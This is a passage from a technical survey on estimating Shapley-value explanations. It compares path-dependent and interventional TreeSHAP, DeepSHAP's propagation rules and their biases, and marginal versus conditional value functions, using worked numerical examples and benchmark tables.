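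More data does not help, because the branch weights converge to the wrong quantities. With unlimited data, the first tree's attribution for the first feature would still be 4.25. Filom and colleagues explain that, in general, path-dependent attributions contain ratios of leaf probabilities, such as 0.2/0.3 in this example, while marginal attributions are linear in the probabilities of regions of the input space. When features are independent, the two value functions agree and the problem disappears.

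The null-feature axiom also applies to the tree rather than to the function it computes. A feature that no tree uses always gets zero attribution, but a feature that the function ignores may not. Suppose a tree computes $f=x_1$ but splits on $x_2$ first, then on $x_1$ in each branch. With the AND model's data, $v(\varnothing)=0.5$ and $v(\{2\})=0.667$, so the attributions are (0.417, 0.083), although $x_2$ has no effect on the output. Without the redundant split, they would be (0.5, 0). Completeness holds for both trees, and linearity holds as long as combining ensembles leaves their trees unchanged.

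Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues tested the path-dependent rule on boosted ensembles for 96 benchmark datasets, comparing main effects and interactions, the components from which Shapley values are built, rather than the Shapley values themselves. On 33 datasets, the rule changed the importance of at least one leading component by more than 30% relative to a calculation that used all the data. In the full calculation for a model of personal income, being of prime working age slightly raised the prediction for husbands, beyond the separate effects of age and family role. The path-dependent rule estimated this interaction as zero.

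### The case for the path-dependent version

Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no data beyond the counts stored in the model. This helps when the training data are confidential or no longer available, and the user does not have to choose a background sample.

The path-dependent rule also avoids some unrealistic inputs. Li, Yu and Low (2026) chose it for this reason in *TreeGrad-Ranker*. They cite the argument that marginal sampling evaluates the model on combinations of values that do not occur in the data, which can make explanations open to manipulation. They describe the path-dependent rule as a convenient approximation of the conditional distribution. Suppose a tree splits first on whether a patient is pregnant and then, among pregnant patients, on age. For a pregnant patient, if the pregnancy feature is present and age is absent, the path-dependent rule uses only the ages of pregnant patients,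 while the interventional algorithm would also combine pregnancy with the ages of elderly men.

The protection depends on the order of the splits. If the coalition includes age but not pregnancy, the same tree uses the overall pregnancy rate even for a patient aged 80. The approximation is therefore good for some coalitions and poor for others, and the user cannot control which. A later section discusses whether conditional values are the right target at all.

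### The background sample: cost and error

Interventional TreeSHAP includes every coalition, so the choice of background rows is its only source of statistical error. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of rows. In the AND model, using 1,000 rows instead of 100 reduces the standard deviation for $x_1$ from 0.04 to 0.012, but takes ten times as long.

Filom and colleagues reported that the shap library's documentation recommended 100 to 1,000 rows. In 2025, however, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues noted that the library used no more than 100, so they had to modify it to test larger samples. In their comparison on 96 datasets, a sample of 50 rows produced a discrepancy of more than 30% in a leading component on 18 datasets, and a sample of 100 rows did so on 9. They suggest comparing the results from 100 rows with those from 200 to check whether 100 are enough.

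Even when features are independent, the path-dependent rule can be less accurate than an interventional calculation on the same data, because it estimates each branch weight from only the rows that reached that node, and there may be few of these deep in a tree. In simulations with 500 training rows and uncorrelated features, path-dependent TreeSHAP was less accurate than a calculation that used all the rows for every weight.

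Newer algorithms make large background samples affordable. The marginal value function of a tree can be written as

$$v(S)=\sum_{\text{leaves}}c\cdot\mathbf 1[x\text{ meets the conditions on }S]\cdot r_{\bar S},$$

where $r_{\bar S}$ is the share of background rows that meet the leaf's conditions on the absent features. These shares do not depend on $x$, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every prediction. They also show exactly where the two versions of TreeSHAP differ. For $S=\{1\}$ in tree A, the interventional share is 0.6, because 60 of all 100 rows have $x_2=1$. The path-dependent share is 0.8, because it counts only the 50 rows that reached the split.

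PLTreeShap, from 2023, processes the background data in advance in this way. The computation for $m$ background rows and $n$ predictions then grows with $m+n$ instead of $mn$ (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025, *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*). FastPD, by Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, stores the shares for every subset of the features on each path, which also gives the main effects and interactions. They timed these methods on an ensemble of 20 trees of depth 5, using the same 8,000 rows as the background and the inputs to explain.

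| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Evaluating the model for every coalition and row | 13,722 seconds |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | 295 seconds |
| PLTreeShap | 1.26 seconds |
| FastPD | 1.26 seconds |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.09 seconds |

With an eighth as many rows, interventional TreeSHAP took 4.86 seconds, so its running time grew by a factor of about 60, close to the 64 expected when both numbers increase eightfold. FastPD's disadvantage is its worst-case running time of $O(2^{D+F}(m+n))$ per tree, where $F$ is the number of features the tree uses. FastPD therefore suits boosted ensembles of shallow trees better than forests of deep ones.

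Filom and colleagues developed an algorithm that computes marginal attributions without background rows for CatBoost, a boosting library whose trees use the same feature and threshold for every split at a given level. The leaves of such a tree form a complete grid, so the number of training rows in each leaf is enough to work out the share of rows that meet any combination of the tree's conditions. The algorithm calculates the attributions for every leaf in advance and stores them in a table. Explaining a prediction then only involves looking up one leaf per tree, and the whole training set serves as the background.

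### Which version the shap library runs

The version of TreeSHAP that the shap library runs depends on how the user calls it. According to Laberge and Pequignot (2022), the library uses the interventional algorithm by default when the user supplies a reference dataset. If the user passes only an XGBoost model, the library returns path-dependent values computed by XGBoost's own code, according to Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu's *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026). Supplying background data therefore changes the value function as well as the running time. Wettenstein and colleagues call the path-dependent version the most widely used in practice, and Sarpong and Commey say that the practical literature on SHAP now widely recognises the difference between the two. The term "TreeSHAP values" is ambiguous unless the author names the version and any background sample.

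### Rounding errors in deep trees

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is exact in theory but can lose accuracy on a computer, which stores only a limited number of digits. It represents coalitions through polynomial coefficients that become very large on long paths. The final step adds and subtracts these coefficients to produce a small number, so rounding errors that are negligible relative to the coefficients can be larger than the result.

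Wettenstein and colleagues tested this by training increasingly deep trees on a dataset of clothing images and measuring how far the attributions were from the correct total. The original algorithm became unstable beyond depth 32. XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6, so the problem mainly affects models that users have deliberately allowed to grow deep. These errors break completeness, so the library's additivity check can detect them. The check can't detect the ranking reversal between trees A and B, because the sum is still correct in that case.

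Some faster algorithms are less numerically stable than the original. Linear TreeShap (2022) reduces the running time from $O(TLD^2)$ to $O(TLD)$. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) found it 4 to 20 times faster than the original algorithm on five text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep. But Linear TreeShap recovers the attributions by inverting a matrix that magnifies small errors, and the magnification grows exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found that the magnification already exceeded 100,000 at depth 20. In their tests, Linear TreeShap's numerical error was up to $10^{15}$ times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

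TreeGrad-Shap avoids polynomial coefficients by writing the Shapley value as an integral. Suppose every feature other than $i$ is present independently with probability $p$. The average contribution of $i$ under this rule, averaged again over all $p$ from 0 to 1, is its Shapley value. For one leaf this gives

$$\phi_i=c\,(o_i-z_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}\bigl(z_j(1-p)+o_jp\bigr)\,dp .$$

In tree A, the attribution of $x_1$ is $0.5\int_0^1(0.8+0.2p)\,dp=0.45$, the same as before. Every factor in the product lies between 0 and 1, so no large numbers have to cancel.

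Because the product is a polynomial in $p$, this integral can be computed exactly with a quadrature rule, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum of the integrand's values at a few points. The Gauss–Legendre rule with $k$ points is exact for polynomials up to degree $2k-1$. A path with $d$ different features gives a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$, so about $d/2$ points are enough, and TreeGrad-Shap uses that many.

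Wettenstein and colleagues' Quadrature-TreeSHAP performs the same calculation with 8 points for every tree. The result is exact for paths with up to 16 different features and approximate for longer ones. In tests on trees with up to 48 different features on a path, the error was no larger than the rounding error of the stored numbers, and adding points brought no practical improvement. Using a fixed number of points also lets the processor evaluate several at once. On 12 XGBoost ensembles, the method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as the original algorithm on a CPU. It was also 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as an existing GPU version on the 11 ensembles that version could handle.

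Wettenstein and colleagues' CPU code has replaced the original algorithm in XGBoost's development version, for the release after 3.2.0. The shap library calls XGBoost's code, so shap users will get the same improvement in speed and accuracy. The value function is still path-dependent, so trees A and B will still produce opposite rankings.

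## DeepSHAP: passing contributions back through a neural network

TreeSHAP is fast because it uses a tree's splits as well as its outputs, and DeepSHAP uses a neural network's layers in a similar way. It measures how far each unit's output is from its baseline value, and passes these changes back from the prediction to the features in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. But it gives exact Shapley values only for some networks. For the others, a larger background sample does not remove the error.

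### Multipliers

DeepSHAP builds on an earlier method called DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on the baseline and records every unit's value both times. If a unit's input changes by $\Delta u$ between the two runs and its output by $\Delta y$, its multiplier is

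$$m=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta u}.$$

A multiplier is the slope over the whole step from baseline to input, whereas a gradient is the slope at one point. For $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the gradient at $x=2$ is zero. But from the baseline $x'=0$, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is 0.5. The feature changes by 2, so its contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

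For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. A chain rule then combines the layers:

$$m_{x_i\to f}=\sum_j m_{x_i\to h_j}\,m_{h_j\to f},\qquad \hat\phi_i=m_{x_i\to f}\,(x_i-x'_i),$$

where the $h_j$ are the units in between. The contributions to each unit add up to that unit's change, so the total stays at $f(x)-f(x')$ through every layer and completeness holds. When $\Delta u$ is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

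### Rescale and RevealCancel

A typical unit adds many weighted inputs and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to the sum. Under the Rescale rule, all these inputs share the multiplier $\Delta y/\Delta u$, so the rule can miss an input's effect when another input cancels it. For example, a network can compute $\min(x_1,x_2)$ as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. At (1,3) with baseline (0,0), the ReLU outputs 0 at both points, so its multiplier is 0 and Rescale gives (1, 0). IG gives the same result, but the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

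The RevealCancel rule separates the inputs that raise the sum, by a total of $p$, from those that lower it, by a total of $q<0$. If $u'$ is the sum at the baseline, the first group's share of the change is

$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(u'+p)-\sigma(u')\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(u'+p+q)-\sigma(u'+q)\bigr],$$

and the second group gets the rest. This is the group's average contribution over the two orders in which the groups could arrive. In the minimum example, $p=1$ and $q=-3$, so the groups get 0.5 and −0.5, and the final attributions are (0.5, 0.5).

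*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) describes Rescale and RevealCancel as partition approximations. Each rule divides a unit's inputs into $K$ groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group, and splits that value among the group's inputs in proportion to their linear contributions. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups would be more accurate, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with $K$.

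The same three researchers tested the rules in an earlier workshop paper, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019), on the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$ with a zero baseline and 100 random inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. The table shows the calculation for one input in that range, (800, 200, −400, −500).

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
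| Exact Shapley values | 500 | 150 | −250 | −300 | 100 |
| Rescale | 800 | 200 | −400 | −500 | 100 |
| RevealCancel | 480 | 120 | −222 | −278 | 100 |

The unit is on at both the input and the baseline, so Rescale treats it as linear and misses the coalitions in which the negative features switch it off. RevealCancel includes one such coalition, the two negative features without the positive ones, and its mean absolute error is 25, compared with 175 for Rescale. Over the 100 random inputs, a variant called RevealCancel-Mean was much closer to the exact values than Rescale and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel.

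Rescale is sometimes preferable to RevealCancel. If only noise changes a unit's input and the unit never switches on, Rescale passes nothing back, while RevealCancel may credit the positive and negative parts of the change separately. On simulated DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results with Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect short patterns, and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer.

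### Averaging over background inputs

DeepLIFT explains a prediction relative to a single baseline. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee proposed DeepSHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that uses the mean of the data as the baseline and passes back Shapley values computed for each component of the network. That baseline is correct for linear models but not in general, because a nonlinear model's output at the mean input usually differs from its mean output.

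The AND model shows the difference. On binary inputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ computes AND. With the data distribution from the first section, the mean input is (0.5, 0.6), and the network outputs 0.1 there. At the input (1,1) it outputs 1, and the multiplier is 1, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.4). They sum to 0.9, but the prediction is only 0.6 above the average output of 0.4.

In a 2019 paper, Chen, Lundberg and Lee replaced the mean with an average over baselines. Their method runs DeepLIFT once for each background row, then averages the attributions. In the AND example, DeepLIFT is exact for each of the four possible rows, so the average is the exact marginal result, (0.35, 0.25). The shap library now works this way, with one backward pass per background row, according to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025).

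Averaging also helps with images. A black pixel matches an all-black baseline, so its attribution is zero even if it belongs to the object the network recognised. On photographs of dark objects, Chen, Lundberg and Lee found that using 1,000 random training images as baselines gave these pixels substantial credit, and that results were consistent across different samples of 1,000.

The choice of rows still matters. When a 74-year-old man's predicted mortality was explained relative to the general population, age and gender dominated. When he was compared with other older men, gender had no effect and physical activity mattered much more.

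### Where the bias enters

The chain rule for multipliers looks like the one for gradients, but it does not generally hold for Shapley values, as Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*. The rule is correct in a chain of units with one input each, because the intermediate changes cancel, but errors arise when a unit combines several features.

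For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-3)$ at (3,1) with baseline (0,0), the output is 1 only if both features are present, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). DeepSHAP divides the ReLU's change of 1 in proportion to what each feature adds to the sum inside it. Since $x_1$ adds 3 and $x_2$ adds 1, the result is (0.75, 0.25), even though the attributions for the sum and for the ReLU are each exact on their own. RevealCancel also gives (0.75, 0.25), because both features push the sum in the same direction.

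*Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) provides further evidence that exact Shapley values at each step do not guarantee exact values for the whole network. Its networks, called ShapNets, consist of small modules, usually with two to four inputs, that compute their own Shapley values by enumeration. With one layer of modules, summing the modules' values gives the exact Shapley values for the whole network. With several layers, each module's values are still exact, but the paper proves only that the network's values satisfy completeness and give absent features no credit.

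DeepSHAP is exact for linear models. It is also exact if each nonlinear unit depends on only one feature, because the unit's effect then doesn't have to be divided among features. The same is true if no unit switches on or off at any mixture of the input and the baseline, because the network then behaves like a linear model. Its results can also be exact by coincidence.

The small ReLU network from the first section is an example of such a coincidence. Its two forms, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues used them to show that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, which IG satisfies. The table shows the results of applying the Rescale rule at (3,1) with baseline (0,0).

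| | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|
| Inner ReLU for $x_1$ | input +3, output +3, multiplier 1 | input +3, output +2, multiplier 2/3 |
| Inner ReLU for $x_2$ | input +1, output +1, multiplier 1 | input +1, output +1, multiplier 1 |
| Outer ReLU | input +2, output +1, multiplier 0.5 | input +1, output +1, multiplier 1 |
| Attribution of $x_1$ | 3 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Attribution of $x_2$ | −1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

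The exact Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5), so the attributions for the first form are correct and those for the second are wrong. Both pairs sum to 1, so checking the sum does not reveal the error. RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both forms because no group in either network contains more than one feature.

The first form is also unreliable. With the baseline (1,0), the exact values are still (1.5, −0.5), but Rescale gives (2, −1) for both forms. If half of the background rows are (0,0) and half are (1,0), DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule returns (1.75, −0.75) for the first form and (2, −1) for the second, regardless of the number of rows. More rows only bring the result closer to the average of the biased attributions. The calculation has no randomness for a fixed background, so repeating it returns the same numbers and doesn't reveal the error.

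Rescale can violate other axioms too. A network that subtracts the first form from the second outputs 0 for every input, so neither feature has any effect. Relative to (0,0), Rescale still gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.5 and $x_2$ an attribution of −0.5, which violates the null-feature axiom. The minimum example violates symmetry, because the two features have interchangeable effects but receive attributions of 1 and 0. Linearity holds if the combined model runs the original networks side by side and adds their outputs.

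### Layers without a rule

DeepLIFT's rules cover weighted sums and activation functions with one input. Many networks also contain layers that combine several activations nonlinearly, and the attributions then depend on how the software handles those layers.

For some of these layers, Shapley values can be computed exactly. One example is the maximum, which image networks use in pooling layers. Shrikumar and colleagues listed it as an open problem in 2017, and Lundberg and Lee gave an algorithm that computes its Shapley values in time proportional to $n^2$ for $n$ inputs. For inputs of 5, 4 and 0 with a zero baseline, the gradient assigns the whole output of 5 to the largest input. The Shapley values are (3, 2, 0), because the first two inputs split the 4 that either could provide and the largest gets the remaining 1.

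If the software falls back on the gradient for a product of activations, the contributions may not add up to the change in the product. Suppose $a$ rises from 0 to 2 and $b$ from 0 to 3, so that $ab$ rises from 0 to 6. Multiplying the gradient at the input by each factor's change gives each factor 6, for a total of 12. The Shapley value of $a$ is its change times the average of $b$ at the baseline and at the input, which is 2 × 1.5 = 3, and $b$ also gets 3. Using Shapley values for products takes little compute and restores completeness, but the chain rule can still introduce errors between layers.

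Attention layers, the main component of transformers, contain such products twice. They multiply activations called values by attention weights, and they compute those weights from products of other activations. One shortcut is to hold the attention weights $w$ fixed at what they are for the input. If $z$ is a value activation and $z'$ its baseline, the change in $wz$ is $w\,\Delta z+z'\,\Delta w$. The shortcut keeps only the first term, so a feature gets no credit for changing the attention weights.

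Batch normalisation causes no problem because it uses a fixed mean and standard deviation at prediction time, which makes it linear. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the current activations, which changes with the input. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, suppose an activation rises from 1 to 4 while the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2. The normalised value rises from 1 to 2, but a program that treats the final standard deviation as fixed passes back 3/2 instead of 1. Shortcuts like these generally leave a completeness gap, so they can be detected, unlike the Rescale bias.

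### Measured errors

Few studies have directly measured DeepSHAP's error, because exact Shapley values for neural networks take so much computation. In 2026 Boetius and colleagues noted that researchers had tested Shapley estimators only on very small networks or on other kinds of model. Their exact values at up to $2^{25}$ coalitions would allow a harder test, but their main comparison covers KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP and Tree MSR, not DeepSHAP.

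*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) compared DeepSHAP with exact Shapley values on networks that identify errors in quantum computers. With 12 binary inputs, there are only 4,096 coalitions, so the researchers could enumerate them for 14,000 data points. They used 1,000 background samples for both methods. DeepSHAP seemed to give too much credit to hook errors, in which one fault spreads to several qubits, but the researchers' interpretation of the network stayed the same. This is reassuring for that application but is only weak evidence about networks with thousands of inputs, where many more features share each unit.

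The main comparison with another fast method dates from 2019, when Ancona and colleagues developed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) to avoid the chain rule. For each feature and coalition size, DASP represents a random coalition of that size as a probability distribution over the network's inputs. It passes the mean and variance through the layers, with and without the feature, and averages the differences in output over all sizes. On three datasets, Ancona and colleagues found its estimates significantly closer to the Shapley values than those of existing attribution methods. Chen and colleagues' survey cites this experiment as evidence that DASP is less biased than DeepLIFT.

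DASP is accurate, but it needs about $2n^2$ passes through the network to cover every coalition size for every feature, or 20,000 passes for 100 features. It also assumes a zero baseline, although the survey suggests that it could be adapted. ShapNets avoid the approximation only in their single-layer form, which predicts less accurately than other deep models. They also cannot explain a network that is already trained.

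Most other evidence comes from ablation tests, which replace the features with the largest attributions and measure how much the output changes. In their 2022 paper, Chen, Lundberg and Lee ran such a test on a convolutional network whose features fed a boosted tree model that recognised handwritten zeros. DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as permutation sampling. The other three methods each used 100,000 samples, according to the 2021 preprint of the same paper, and DeepSHAP was about ten times faster.

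Ablation tests mainly check the ranking of features, not the size of their attributions. In the four-feature example above, Rescale overstates the attribution of $x_1$ by 60%, but it ranks the features in the same order as the exact values, so an ablation test would give both sets of attributions the same score.

### Speed and mixed pipelines

DeepSHAP's main advantage is that the number of backward passes it needs does not depend on the number of features. With 100 background rows it takes about 100 passes, whether the input has ten features or ten thousand. Permutation sampling needs about one evaluation per feature for every ordering.

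The backward pass also produces a multiplier for every unit inside the network. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) therefore uses DeepSHAP to score individual neurons and locate faults across a whole network without the computation that sampling would require.

G-DeepSHAP, by Chen, Lundberg and Lee, extends the method to pipelines that mix neural networks, trees and linear models. Suppose a bank's tree model uses a credit score that another company computes. An applicant's score is 60 points above the baseline's, and TreeSHAP attributes 0.3 of the bank's prediction to the score, or 0.005 per point. If the credit company attributes 40 of those points to payment history and 20 to the age of the accounts, these features get 0.2 and 0.1 of the bank's prediction. Neither company has to reveal its model, but both must use the same baselines.

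KernelSHAP and permutation sampling need access to the whole pipeline, so they cannot explain a pipeline whose owners keep their models private. To compare the methods, Chen, Lundberg and Lee simulated a lending pipeline of three models that they could access in full. In an ablation test with 1,000 applicants and 100 baselines, G-DeepSHAP was competitive with the best methods and several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and permutation sampling. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend G-DeepSHAP for debugging models and for finding leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest using an interpretable model or a method with axiomatic guarantees, run to completion, where possible.

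Pipelines also introduce errors that do not occur inside a ReLU network. If a good payment history adds 40 points to the score and a large debt removes 40, the score does not change. G-DeepSHAP sets the resulting 0/0 ratio to zero, so both features lose all the credit that passes through the score, even if every model in the pipeline is linear.

The error can be larger when a score changes only slightly. A ReLU's multiplier is always between 0 and 1, but a tree's output can jump, which can make its multiplier much larger. Suppose payment history adds 40 points and debt removes 39.9, and the net rise of 0.1 crosses a threshold that raises the bank's prediction by 0.3. The multiplier is 0.3/0.1 = 3 per point, so payment history gets 120 and debt gets −119.7. The exact values are 0.3 and 0, and both pairs sum to 0.3. A Shapley value averages differences between model outputs, so it cannot exceed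 the range of those outputs, and users can recognise this failure when an attribution does.

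## What happens when features are correlated

The estimators described so far all approximate the Shapley values of a given value function, and their error is the distance from those values. When features are correlated, the choice of value function also matters, because the exact marginal and conditional Shapley values differ.

### Two substitutions in the definition of SHAP

Lundberg and Lee started from the conditional value function and simplified it in two steps:

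$$\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=\mathbb E_{X_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S}[f(x_S;X_{\bar S})]\approx\mathbb E_{X_{\bar S}}[f(x_S;X_{\bar S})]\approx f(x_S;\mathbb E[X_{\bar S}]).$$

The first two expressions are equal. The first approximation assumes that the features are independent, which gives the marginal value function. The second also assumes that the model is linear, so that its output at the average input equals its average output. Lundberg and Lee call both assumptions optional, but in practice users accept them when they choose a method.

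| Value function | Assumptions | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | None | The definition of SHAP values; specialised estimators such as those in the R package shapr |
| Marginal | Independent features | Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP with background rows; interventional TreeSHAP; DeepSHAP averaged over background rows |
| Single mean input | Independent features and a linear model | DeepSHAP as first proposed; any estimator whose only background row is the mean |

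Path-dependent TreeSHAP does not fit into the table, because its branch weights reflect some of the dependence between features but not all of it.

Replacing the background rows with their mean also makes the result depend on how the model is written. In the AND example, the mean input gave (0.5, 0.4) for the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. The formula $x_1x_2$ agrees with the network on all binary inputs but gives (0.4, 0.3) with the same baseline.

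### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Marginal and conditional values differ most when one feature duplicates another. Suppose a model computes $f=x_1$, and the data also contain an unused feature $x_3$ that always equals $x_1$. Both features are 1 for the input we want to explain, and each of their two possible values occurs in half the data.

| Value function | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{3\})$ | $v(\{1,3\})$ | $(\phi_1,\phi_3)$ |
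|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |

The rows differ only in $v(\{3\})$, because only the conditional value function takes into account that $x_1$ must be 1 when $x_3$ is.

As in the AND model, more sampling does not close this gap. With 10,000 random background rows, a 95% interval for the marginal attribution of $x_1$ is 0.49 to 0.51, while the definition of SHAP gives 0.25.

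The conditional values give half the credit to $x_3$, which has no effect on the output. This violates the null-feature axiom if the axiom is taken to mean that a feature that never changes the model $f$ should get zero. If the axiom instead covers features that never change the value function $v$, it does not apply to $x_3$, which raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1 when it joins the empty coalition. Shapley's theorem is about $v$, so it holds for both rows of the table.

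Weaker correlations have a proportionally smaller effect in simple cases. For a linear model $f=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ whose features are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the marginal attribution of $x_1$ is $\beta_1x_1$ and the conditional one is

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

The attribution of $x_2$ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. For example, if the model ignores $x_2$, $\beta_1=1$, and both features equal 1, a correlation of 0.5 changes the attributions from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25). Linearity therefore justifies only the second approximation, which replaces the marginal average with the model's output at the mean input. The independence assumption can still change the attributions.

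### Which value function should an explanation use?

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for the conditional value function. They want $v(S)$ to represent what we can say about the prediction if we know only the features in $S$, and the conditional expectation is the guess that minimizes expected squared error. It also keeps the model's inputs close to its training data. The marginal value function combines values from different people or objects, and the model's output for such unrealistic combinations may be meaningless.

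Another argument for conditional values applies when the aim is to learn about the world instead of the model. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset that records one quantity in two units, so that $x_1=2x_2$. The models $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ both equal $21x_2$ on every real input. If both features average zero, the marginal attributions at (2, 1) are (20, 1) for the first model and (2, 19) for the second. The conditional values are (10.5, 10.5) for both. A scientist looking for risk factors for a disease would not want the answer to depend on which of the two formulas the training algorithm produced.

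The argument for marginal values is causal. Aas and colleagues describe how Janzing and colleagues (2020) replace conditioning on an observed value with an intervention that sets it. A computer can set $x_3$ to 1 without changing $x_1$, however closely the two are related in the world. If the question is what the model does with its inputs, the marginal value function is therefore the right target and doesn't have to be justified as an approximation. Sundararajan and Najmi instead favour a fixed baseline, which also gives zero to features the model doesn't use and does not require estimating a distribution. In the duplicated feature example, the baseline (0,0) gives attributions of (1, 0).

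*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a 2020 paper by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, names these two aims in its title. According to Aas and colleagues, it concludes that neither is preferable in general and that the choice depends on the application. For example, suppose a lending model reads a postcode group, $x_1$, but not a protected attribute, $x_3$, that matches it exactly. An auditor who asks whether the model reads the protected attribute should use marginal values, which correctly give it zero. But the model's decisions still differ completely between the two groups. This violates demographic parity, the requirement that predictions be statistically independent of the attribute, and only the conditional values reveal the violation.

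Kumar and colleagues object to both choices in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Marginal values depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, and conditional values depend on which redundant features are in the dataset. If we add three more copies of $x_1$ to the example, its conditional attribution falls from 0.25 to 0.1, although neither the model nor the information available to it has changed. Kumar and colleagues argue that fixing such problems adds complications, such as the need for causal reasoning.

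### Estimating conditional expectations

A user who chooses conditional values has to estimate an average for every coalition, usually from data that contain no exact match for the input. Aas and colleagues changed only this part of KernelSHAP and kept its regression. They proposed several ways to generate the absent features:

- The Gaussian method fits one multivariate Gaussian distribution to the data. The absent features then also have a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S)$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the data and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix.
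- The copula method first converts each feature to a Gaussian scale according to its ranks, applies the same formula and converts the results back. This allows for skewed features.
- The empirical method uses real training rows and gives each one a weight of $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $D$ measures how far the row is from the input on the features in $S$.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls a trade-off between bias and variance in the empirical method. With a small $\sigma$, the method uses only the closest rows, so the estimate has little bias but high variance. With a very large $\sigma$, it weights all rows equally and gives the marginal value function again. Close matches become rare as the coalition grows, so Aas and colleagues recommend using the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian or copula method for larger ones.

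Another approach estimates $v(S)$ directly, without generated inputs, by training a regression model to predict $f(x)$ from the features in $S$. This works because the conditional expectation minimises the squared error. Each coalition can have its own regression, or a single surrogate can cover them all if it also receives a list of the features present.

### How accurate the estimates are

Testing these methods requires data whose true conditional distribution is known, so Aas and colleagues used simulated datasets with three and ten features for their main experiments. They trained each model on 2,000 rows, explained 100 predictions, and repeated this ten times. They included every coalition, so the errors come from the value function rather than from sampling coalitions.

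One experiment used a linear model with three Gaussian features, whose correlation ranged from 0 to 0.98. Ordinary KernelSHAP worked well when the features were independent, but every conditional method was more accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian method generally did best, as expected with Gaussian features. When the data formed two separate clusters, the empirical methods did best.

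The table shows the mean absolute error in a harder test with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a boosted tree model.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with marginal values | 1.182 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical and copula combined | 0.236 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

The best method reduced the error by a factor of about six. The Gaussian method was more accurate than the copula method even though the features were far from Gaussian. But the comparison measures error against conditional Shapley values, so KernelSHAP's error of 1.182 is mostly the difference between marginal and conditional values. A user who wants marginal values would attribute most of the error to the other methods.

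Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, many of them strongly correlated. For one customer, the marginal and conditional attributions of a feature describing variation in the credit account balance had opposite signs. Because the true attributions for such data are unknown, Aas and colleagues checked the generated inputs instead. Those from their combined method were generally closer to real rows, except where the absent and present features were almost uncorrelated.

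*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compared a wider range of estimators. The simulations used eight Gaussian features, with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbours and weaker ones between features further apart. Each experiment used 1,000 training rows and 250 predictions.
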